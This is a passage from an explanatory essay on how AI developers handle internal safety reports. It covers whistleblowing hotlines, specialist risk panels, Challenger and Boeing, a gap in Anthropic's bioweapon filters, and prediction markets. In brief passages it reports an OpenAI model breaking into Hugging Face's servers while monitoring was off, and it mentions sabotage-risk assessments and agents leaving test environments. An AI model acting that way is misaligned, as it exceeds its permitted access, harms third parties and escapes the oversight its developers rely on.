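A company with many reports may have many problems, or its staff may be more willing to report them, as in Edmondson's better-managed hospital units. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tried to separate these explanations using nearly two million NAVEX reports from over 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reports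 mostly reflected the number of problems.

Stubben and Welch's earlier summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), gives the size of the effect in a smaller sample. They measured how actively companies used their internal reporting systems, partly by counting reports. Companies with use one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but not extreme difference, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. Over one year, the differences were 3.9% and 8.9%. They found no sign that active use led to more complaints to regulators.

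This doesn't prove that reports prevented lawsuits. Companies with weaker governance used their systems less, and good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Over half of the reports in the published study were about human resources, so a company that reads them could avoid many employment lawsuits without getting better at spotting technical dangers. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a busy hotline is generally a bad sign.

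A hotline also has to work. Harvard researcher Eugene Soltes tested whether hotlines do in *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018) by sending four invented inquiries to each of nearly 250 companies through their online forms or email addresses. The inquiries concerned financial manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. He wrote them casually because compliance officers had told him that his first drafts were too precise to pass for real reports.

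A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle on their phone, web or email line, such as a disconnected number, a link to the wrong page or an email address that no longer worked. One used caller ID to identify callers to its supposedly anonymous line. Another 13% or so openly discouraged anonymous reports, and these tended to have signs of weak financial controls. But more than 90% of companies responded in good time to the inquiries that got through. Soltes concluded that companies ignore their hotlines less than people commonly suspect.

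Soltes could see whether companies replied, though, not whether they would have found the truth. He gave them only two weeks and never answered their follow-up questions, partly because his university's lawyers worried about wasting the companies' money. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) warns that these systems can also create a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common.

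Soltes's account of the security firm ADT shows how little a working hotline can achieve. ADT's ethics hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, but according to one of the company's audit managers, nobody adequately investigated them before 2014. The company later found that at least seven calls over two years had concerned a single theft scheme, which cost it more than $100,000. The manager thought that a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. The hotline received only about one allegation every three or four days, but nobody had the job of following them up and comparing them.

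### When a report protects the reporter's job

One argument for protecting only a few employees is that others might file false reports to save their jobs. Companies can't easily measure how often this happens because they don't know how much misconduct they have missed. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory game at the University of Hamburg in which the experimenters could measure it, because they knew exactly who had done what.

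The students played in groups of four. An "employer" could break a rule, which earned the employer money and harmed a third person. An "employee" knew whether the employer had broken the rule and could ask a "prosecutor" to investigate. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived. At the end of the round, the employer could dismiss the employee, and had a financial reason to do so if the employee was less productive. In one version employees had no protection, and in another the employer couldn't dismiss anyone who had reported, even if the report was false.

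| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 14% | 38% |
| Less productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
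| Misconduct that nobody detected | 29% | 38% |

Protection made people much more willing to report real misconduct, but it also led most of the less productive employees to lie. Prosecutors became less responsive, and detection did not improve, though the researchers' theory had predicted it would.

Given the game's payoffs, a prosecutor gained from investigating only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. The share fell from just above that threshold to just below it, so it was reasonable for prosecutors to ignore reports. But false reports didn't fully explain why they did. In a further version, an employee got protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. This removed the reason to lie, and 76% of reports were true, a higher share than without any protection. Prosecutors still investigated only 79% of the reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors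 may underestimate how informative reports are when they know reporters are protected.

That is a real warning for AI developers, because managers who expect protected employees to abuse the system could dismiss good reports along with bad ones. False reports would probably be rarer in a company than in the game, where they carried no penalty and looked exactly like true ones. A real employee has a reputation and has to describe something that an investigator can check. The researchers also expect fewer false claims outside the laboratory. SB 53 also sets a higher bar than the game did, because it requires an employee to have reasonable cause.

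The stakes are also different from those in the game, where a prosecutor lost only a few points by missing misconduct, so it made sense to ignore reports that were true 58% of the time. If an investigation costs $10,000 and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the report is true, it is worth investigating a report with a one in 100,000 chance of being true. This can't be the whole rule, because anyone can claim that a billion dollars is at stake, but it shows why a developer shouldn't close a safety channel just because most of the reports are wrong.

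### Sorting the reports, and what it costs

The practical way to handle noise is triage, which means reading every report quickly and then spending more time on those that need it. Suppose that in the invented company a first reading takes one hour and a full investigation takes 40. The 41 reports and the roughly five investigations that follow would take about 230 hours a year, a little over a tenth of one person's working time. If false alarms rose tenfold to 400, the total would be about 2,000 hours, or slightly more than one full-time job, which is manageable for a company with 4,000 staff.

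The company could also tell the reviewer to be more lenient. If the reviewer passed 95% of true reports and 30% of false ones, the chance that investigators hear of the hazard would rise from 56% to 62%, and the total time would rise from about 230 hours to 560. Those six percentage points would not justify an extra 330 hours if the worst outcome is an inaccurate expense claim, but they easily would if the hazard could help someone build a biological weapon.

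The noise objection is much stronger if the company doesn't hire enough reviewers. Suppose 400 false alarms arrive, the same part-time reviewer has to rush, and the share of true reports that gets through drops from 80% to 40%. The chance that investigators hear of the hazard then falls to 33%, well below what the three specialists could have managed. Reviewers also can't always fill in for one another. The few people who can judge a biological risk may be the same people testing the next model, and they will be busiest just before a launch, when worried colleagues are likely to report the most.

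By the late 2010s, staff in England's National Health Service were sending about two million patient-safety reports a year to a national database. Clinicians to review them were scarce, so national reviewers sensibly concentrated on the small share that involved death or severe harm. But this meant they might not individually read a report of a mistake that could have killed someone and by luck hurt nobody, although the hospital itself could still act on it. Sorting by past harm would be even worse for an AI developer, because the catastrophes it most wants to prevent have not happened yet.

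Delays can also grow without a surge in reports. The median time that organisations in NAVEX's data took to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025, while the number of reports per employee rose by only 5%. NAVEX can't say why, but suggests possible causes ranging from staff cuts to new AI tools whose output people have to check. A month may be acceptable for a complaint about a rude colleague, but it is a long time when the report concerns a bioweapon filter that has been left off.

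The first person to read a report would do better to ask how bad the problem would be if the report were true, and how easily someone could check. The engineer's report describes a problem that would be serious and is easy to check. An authorised tester could send a few forbidden questions through the contractor pipeline and see whether the filter blocks them, which might take an hour. Nobody needs to estimate how likely she is to be right or how reliable she has been. Many reports about safeguards are probably easy to check too, because a safeguard is supposed to do something that people can observe.

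Triage adds another step at which warnings can be lost. A reviewer with a blind spot will reject the same kind of report every time, and one who works for the manager a report concerns may have reasons to reject it. A second person could catch some of these errors by rereading a random sample of the rejected reports. If the reviewer rejects 36 reports a year, rereading all of them would take about a week. The reviewer could also sit outside the chain of command, as in aviation's confidential reporting system, and should group related reports to see when a problem has been reported repeatedly.

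No quick test will settle the researcher's objection to weeks of almost unsupervised experiments, because everyone may already agree on the facts. The first reader can recognise within an hour that the concern is serious, which is all that triage can do. Somebody then has to judge whether the experiments are too dangerous to run.

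## Do specialist panels judge risk better, and who can overrule them?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, small groups of specialists and executives judge risk. At OpenAI and Anthropic, specialists advise and executives normally decide. At Google DeepMind, councils give approval, and senior managers lead some of them.

### How the panels work

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of safety leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, appoints them. Before OpenAI releases a powerful new model, the group receives one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. It can ask for more tests, or recommend for or against release. The leadership may reject the recommendation or decide without the group, so members can't block a launch by never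 finishing their review.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above both. It can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse executives' decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, not an OpenAI executive. When the Associated Press asked him in 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

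These rules may not last much longer. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the framework two weeks later, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk for the first time. There is also a dispute about who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The advisory group relies on the reports it receives, so a weaker testing team would weaken the group even if its formal powers stayed the same.

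Anthropic's RSP doesn't set up a standing committee of this kind. Under version 3.4, which was still current in early December 2026, the company's subject experts draft each Risk Report, and the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say. The officer also reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy and decides what it means where the wording is unclear. The policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer. The same two people can also propose changes to the policy, though the board has to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

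After the executives send their decision to the board and the trust, the trust can demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. When The Next Web covered the August 2026 report, the trust had not asked for a review of it. Inside the company, at least 200 employees receive the full report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with a few redactions.

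Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. The RSP doesn't mention this team, so any influence it has depends on custom and on whether executives listen.

An executive with this much authority can also be more careful than the rules require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up. But a decision that depends on one person's judgment is easier to reverse than one that depends on a rule.

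Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability, the company prepares a response plan for one or more corporate governance bodies to approve. One is the AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg, which studies the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Another is the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects and was co-chaired by the chief operating officer in 2025. A third council belongs to Google as a whole. The framework doesn't specify who appoints the members or what happens if they disagree with the CEO.

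| Body | Who chooses it | What it does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | CEO or delegate | Recommends | CEO or delegate, then the board |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Board | Oversees, can delay releases | Presumably the full board |
| Anthropic: subject experts | Policy doesn't specify | Assess risks and draft reports | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
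| Anthropic: CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board chooses the CEO; policy is silent on the officer | Decide | Board; the trust too in special cases |
| Google DeepMind: safety councils | Framework doesn't specify | Review and approve plans | Framework doesn't specify |

A company or its business partner can also bypass a panel. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's models, but Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board reviewed it. The public learned of this in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft first denied it and later confirmed it.

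### What specialists add

Some questions need experts. One question in Anthropic's RSP is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists who could design a new biological weapon. The storage engineer with the empty log can't answer that, because it requires knowing what those specialists do, which steps are hard, and how to design a test that measures help with the hard steps.

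Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. A good assessment of a weapons risk has to describe the most promising routes to a weapon, and that description could help an attacker. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It then narrowed this to at least 200 people, explaining that some information was important to the assessment but too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

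Small panels are also easier to hold responsible. If a named group recommends a release and the release goes badly, a board or a court can ask its members what they knew and why they thought it was enough. A forum with several thousand members is much harder to question this way, because each member could reasonably have assumed that someone better informed was dealing with the problem.

Adding experts helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five specialists is right 80% of the time about whether a model is safe to release. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. If all five rely on the same test and their errors come from it, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, the same as any one of them. A company therefore has good reason to ask for reviews from people who didn't do the original work.

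*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models would act harmfully on their own and contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR each reviewed the report with access to unpublished evidence. Both accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but doubted parts of the reasoning and evidence.

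METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) classes its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection raises real doubt about one of the claims, while a critical one probably changes the main conclusion. METR had no critical objections. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the final version had 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR still thought some conclusions about the model's behaviour and about monitoring might be overconfident.

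METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work it depended on. Reviewers have good reason to ask this, because employees may know that a test went wrong even when the written results look fine. A specialist review can thus use an open reporting channel instead of replacing it.

The reviews seem to have changed more than the wording. Bowman and colleagues write that the exercise led them to revise their account of the threats substantially and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. They published both reviews despite disagreeing with some of the criticism. This is good evidence that specialists can disagree usefully with their own company, or with one that has invited them to review its work.

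The exercise is weaker evidence about what happens when specialists object, because both sets of reviewers agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic also ran it voluntarily, on models it had already released. METR has since been more critical, finding that one section of the February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, but METR's reviews cannot stop a release.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest requiring board approval to release any model above a certain level of capability. They also say the older version of the policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because that finding would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards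 or even to pause. The specialists who ran the tests would presumably have known about these consequences.

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine more of its work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and how to settle disputes. It is too early to know how OpenAI will react to a finding it dislikes.

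### Challenger: the engineers said no

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is probably the best-known case of managers overruling specialists. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a conference call with NASA about the next morning's launch. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints between the sections of each booster. The engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal the joints in time, letting hot gas escape. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight, and the forecast was far below that.

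NASA's managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation to delay the Challenger launch. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, which lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA that it now supported the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

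The Rogers Commission, which investigated for the US president, concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at NASA's urging and against its engineers' views "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the officials with the final say on the launch knew that Thiokol had approved it, but not that its engineers had argued for waiting.

The engineers' case was weaker on the night than it looks now. Gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight, but it had also leaked on a warm one, so NASA's managers could reasonably question whether temperature mattered. The engineers had left out the flights without damage, which were needed to answer that question. When the commission later counted all the flights, it found that seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference,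 there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest.

The specialists were therefore right about the danger and had the data to show it, but they had only a few hours to prepare and presented it badly. A reviewer from outside the team might have caught the omission. The managers wrongly treated an incomplete argument against launching as a reason to launch. Boisjoly later testified that he and his colleagues had to prove it was unsafe to fly, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Engineers working on the Columbia mission faced the same demand 17 years later.

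One remedy is to require that the specialists' objections reach whoever makes the final decision. If NASA's rules had required Thiokol to pass on its engineers' objection in writing, the senior launch officials could still have gone ahead, but they would have known what they were overruling. Anthropic's executives similarly have to pass on internal criticism of a Risk Report, but usually only after they have approved the report. When a launch can't be undone, decision-makers need to see the objection before it happens.

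### Tumbler Ridge: a warning about one user

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence, and the company banned it. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and died at the scene.

The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated what to do about the account. Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence and wanted the company to tell the Canadian police, but its leaders decided not to. OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. It says it considered referring the account to the police but decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, which was its test at the time. The details of the debate, including how strongly employees argued and which leaders decided, come from the newspaper's unnamed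 sources.

Unlike Thiokol's engineers, the employees were judging a person rather than a machine, and they had much less evidence. Many people write violent things to a chatbot without intending to hurt anyone. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent content, and only one of the owners is planning an attack. If the company reported all the owners, the police would visit 999 people who weren't planning anything, and some of those visits could go badly. People might also stop asking for help if they knew their conversations could be reported to the police.

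The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. Still, about eight months before the attack, the employees noticed the danger and told people with the power to act, so a better reporting channel would not have made a difference. The problem may have been the test, because "imminent" excludes someone who is dangerous but has no known date or plan. The test also left little room for the reviewers' experience of which users seemed different from the rest. After the attack, OpenAI loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new ones.

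A company that uses a test like this could let reviewers who disagree appeal to someone who didn't write it, such as a lawyer or a clinician with experience of violent threats. This would be slow if staff appealed every case, but here they had months. The appeals would also leave a record to help the company find out whether its leaders or its reviewers are usually right.

### Boeing: specialists who work for the company they check

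The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it authorises some Boeing employees to do some of the checks on its behalf. They have the expertise and can see the designs, but Boeing pays them. The arrangement came under scrutiny after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

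A US House committee investigated the crashes and published its report in 2020. The report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey that included authorised employees, the specialists whose job was to represent the FAA inside the company. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. A survey can't show that pressure caused the crashes. The report also described cases in which authorised employees knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA.

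Congress responded by making it illegal for managers to interfere with this work and by requiring the FAA to approve each person newly chosen to do it. It also ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. After more than 250 interviews and a review of over 4,000 pages of company documents, the panel issued 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety. It also found that some employees were confused about which of Boeing's several reporting systems to use and when.

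By then, Boeing had reorganised the authorised employees so that the managers whose projects they checked had less control over them. The panel thought this was an improvement, but found that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees, particularly through their pay and the rankings that decide who loses work first in a downturn. Engineers who know that next year's ranking depends on people who want the aircraft certified can feel pressure without being threatened.

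Members of AI developers' panels are in a similar position, and in some ways a weaker one. Boeing's authorised employees have a legal duty to a regulator, which they can contact directly and which can refuse to appoint them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is appointed by the leadership it advises. If Boeing's employees felt pressure despite their legal protection, AI safety specialists probably feel some too, especially after OpenAI dismissed three of them in October 2026. A company could reduce the pressure by letting the board appoint panel members, set their pay and approve any dismissal, but it would lose some flexibility and find it harder to remove a bad panel member.

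### Eleven months without a filter

Whether specialists are pressured or overruled matters only after they have noticed a danger. Anthropic's specialists overlooked one for most of a year. In May 2025 the company began to release models with filters that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those filters didn't run on any traffic from its contractor platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which drew on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

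The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. The affected traffic therefore never reached the people or programs that review suspicious conversations. If only the blocking had been off, the logs would normally have shown something odd, such as a month without a single blocked request. Because logging was off too, anyone who wanted to find the gap afterwards had to go back to the raw conversations.

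The contractors' employers, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Many of those firms could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that the filters were supposed to stop. Anthropic now thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models for dangerous answers before April 2026.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used one of its models to search everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the problem. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger. This is reassuring, but it depends on the model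 having marked the right conversations.

Anthropic's specialists had a good opportunity to find the problem when they prepared their first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off. They rated the risk from the models as very low, but they had not considered that harm could occur on the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its February rating from very low to low, and says the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger thezvi agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this is the right concern, and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

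How Anthropic found the gap is less clear. Neither The Next Web nor thezvi names a person or a test that revealed it, so the discovery isn't good evidence for specialists or for an open channel. An outside tip revealed a separate problem on the same platforms that April. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these was among Anthropic's most capable, and it ran without blocking filters for about two weeks of the time they had access. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is a good result for a warning from outside the company.

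Many people were in a position to notice the missing filter. About 95% of the high-risk conversations came from Anthropic's teams or from red-teaming, and the people typing those questions would have seen that nothing blocked them. But the setting was meant for internal use, and testers often work with safeguards turned off on purpose, so an unblocked question may have looked normal. The people who knew where the filters should be running had probably never looked at the contractor platforms.

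Ordinary contractors had even less chance of reporting the problem. Most would never ask about pathogens, and anyone who did would have to admit it to report that the model answered. Under the RSP, Anthropic promises an anonymous reporting process to its own staff, but these contractors worked for other firms. Even so, asking them makes sense because there were so many. If one in 10,000 had known what the filter should do and reported that it didn't, Anthropic could have expected five reports.

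A wider channel would therefore have helped only if Anthropic had also told people what to look for. It could have told everyone on the platforms that the model should refuse certain questions, and given them a simple way to report when it didn't. Before the specialists started their assessment, Anthropic's engineers and vendor managers could have listed every way people reached its models. Staff feedback on the draft Risk Report was a poor substitute, because readers are better at finding a weak argument than at noticing a platform the report never mentions.

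One reviewer of the August report was Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. Its review, which took 24 minutes, called the draft largely faithful but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified. It also objected to Anthropic redacting one incident completely. A model can read far more internal material than a human panel can, which might help identify platforms that nobody thought to consider. But it was reviewing an assessment of how dangerous Claude models are, so Anthropic could hardly treat its review as independent.

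OpenAI's specialists also misjudged whether a model needed monitoring. Monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Two employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier, and they understood the danger better than the people whose estimate decided whether to turn monitoring on. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing.

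## Can anonymous forecasts reveal what employees will not say openly?

When two employees warn executives about poor monitoring, as reportedly happened at OpenAI, the executives can't tell whether two hundred colleagues agree or none do. Anonymous forecasts could show them, because an employee who would never sign an objection might still put the risk at 30% anonymously.

Some evidence suggests that employees will give bad news this way. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) quotes an account of an experiment at Siemens in which at most a few dozen employees bet on whether the company would deliver a software project on time. The bets pointed firmly to a late delivery even when the ordinary planning tools suggested the team could meet the deadline.

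### From a question to a score

A forecasting poll has four steps:

1. **Write a question that someone can settle.** People will argue for ever about whether "our safeguards failed". They can't argue much about whether auditors found, by 30 June, a pipeline on which the bioweapon filter was off for more than seven days in a row.
2. **Collect probabilities.** Each person enters a number without seeing the others' answers, and can change it when she learns something new.
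3. **Combine them.** If five engineers answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is about 21%. The spread matters too, because the person at 60% may have seen something.
4. **Settle the question and score everyone.** Forecasters need feedback to improve, and the company needs to learn whose forecasts deserve more weight.

The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the auditors find a gap, the engineer who answered 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and the one who answered 2% scores 0.96. If they find nothing, the scores are 0.36 and 0.0004.

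This score rewards honesty. Suppose an engineer believes the chance is *p* and reports *q*. Her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports what she believes. If she believes the chance is 20%, her expected penalty is 0.160 if she reports 20% and 0.192 if she reports 2% to please her manager.

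Scoring forecasts encourages an employee to answer honestly only if she cares about her score. If she thinks her manager can work out which answer was hers, a fifth more penalty points for a dishonest forecast gives her little reason to be honest, so scoring has to be combined with real anonymity.

### Rare catastrophes are hard to score

The incentive to report honestly almost disappears for very unlikely events. A 1% chance of a catastrophe ought to worry any executive, but someone who believes the chance is 1% and reports 0% expects a penalty only 0.0001 higher than if she had been honest.

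A logarithmic score penalizes rounding small probabilities down much more than the Brier score does. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who said 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs. Someone who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.1% expects a penalty about 25% higher than for reporting 1% under the logarithmic score, but less than 1% higher under the Brier score. A developer asking about rare dangers should therefore probably use the logarithmic score, with a lowest permitted answer so that one mistake doesn't outweigh the rest of a forecaster's record.

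No scoring method can make up for having too few events to judge forecasts by. If staff forecast 100 independent dangers that each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none occur, and then the people who answered 0% will have the best scores. It could take years to find out who was right.

Extinction is an even harder case, because nobody would be alive afterwards to be scored or paid. A forecaster who expects to be scored only if people survive gets her best score by answering 0%, whatever she believes, and a bet that pays out on extinction is worthless to the winner. The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* favours markets as a way to show outsiders what is happening inside AI developers, but lists this among the unsolved problems.

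A company can partly avoid this problem by asking about more common events that might precede a disaster, such as a filter failing or an agent leaving its test environment. Staff might put the chance of these at 10% or 40%, a range where honest forecasts are rewarded, and the outcomes are known within months. But someone still has to judge how the common event relates to the rare one. NASA's engineers could have accurately forecast that foam would hit the shuttle on flight after flight without learning whether a strike would one day destroy it.

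### How a market differs from a poll

In a prediction market, employees trade shares instead of entering probabilities. A share pays one point if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.30 corresponds to a probability of about 30%. An employee who thinks the chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying, and her purchase pushes the price up.

In a small company she may find nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker that solves this by always offering to trade. It moves the price after each purchase or sale, and its operator chooses how quickly. With one typical setting, a trader who pushes the price from 10% to 20% gains about 69 points if the event happens and loses about 12 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 20%, she expects to gain 4.4 points, but if she believes it is 10%, she expects to lose 3.7. As with the Brier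 score, she does best by moving the price to the probability she believes.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared the automated design with an ordinary market, in which people trade only with each other, on 147 questions about world events. The automated market's error was 14% lower. The ordinary market seemed to do worst on questions that attracted few traders, as most questions about one company's safeguards would.

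### What happened at Google, Ford and Koch

Google ran the best-known company prediction market, Prophit. Employees built it during work time set aside for their own projects and launched it in April 2005. About 20% of Google's staff placed bets over the next three years, according to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. They bet play money, which Google converted into raffle tickets for $10,000 in prizes each quarter. The markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals, with questions such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a product would launch on time.

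In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) analysed data supplied by Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes chemicals, fuels and building materials. The published version (2015) calls Koch "Firm X". Cowgill had helped to create Google's market.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | 58 invited staff |
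| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

Ford provides the fairest comparison, because it already employed an expert to forecast weekly car sales and took the forecasts seriously. But its result is also the least certain, because with only 78 forecasts to compare, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the market and the expert were equally good. The samples at Google and Koch were larger, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz had to infer the experts' forecasts there from the ranges the experts chose when setting up the questions, and the experts may not have tried very hard.

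Google employees who traded in the company's prediction market were too optimistic, most of all about whether their colleagues would finish projects on time. The regression results imply that when the market price implied a 50% chance of finishing on time, the true chance was nearer 25%. Team members and their friends were more likely than others to bet on success. AI developers could face the same bias, because the people who know a safeguard best may also have built it and want to believe that it works.

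Experience seems to have reduced the optimism at Google, which had essentially disappeared by the end of the period as more experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones dropped out. But this improvement may not carry over to new traders, because Schwarz found the same optimism when he started another market at Google years later.

Mood and seating also affected the bets. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that the market priced good outcomes three to four percentage points higher than usual on the day after a 2% rise in Google's share price. Newly hired employees were more optimistic, and people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. If a whole team shares one mistaken belief about a filter, twenty forecasts from that team may contain little more information than one.

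None of these companies compared anonymous forecasts with named ones. Google published rankings of its best traders, and Koch publicised its most successful ones. The results show that employees can forecast business events well, but are weaker evidence that employees will reveal what they are afraid to say.

### Why companies close their markets

Prophit closed because its creators had designed it as a future public product and American gambling law stood in the way, not because its forecasts were bad. They lobbied the federal regulator of futures trading in 2010, but there was little support for looser rules after the financial crisis. Engineers left for other jobs, and the last markets paid out in 2011. Cowgill later wrote that the team should have treated the internal version as a product in its own right.

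Schwarz launched the successor, Gleangen, in April 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees, or 8% of Google's workforce, had placed a bet. Gleangen got official staff in 2022 and was still running in August 2024. Schwarz had hoped to influence decisions but found that few managers would commit resources to it. Those who forecast demand for data centres mostly agreed that Gleangen would be more accurate, but cared more about having a process that hundreds of people could understand and adjust.

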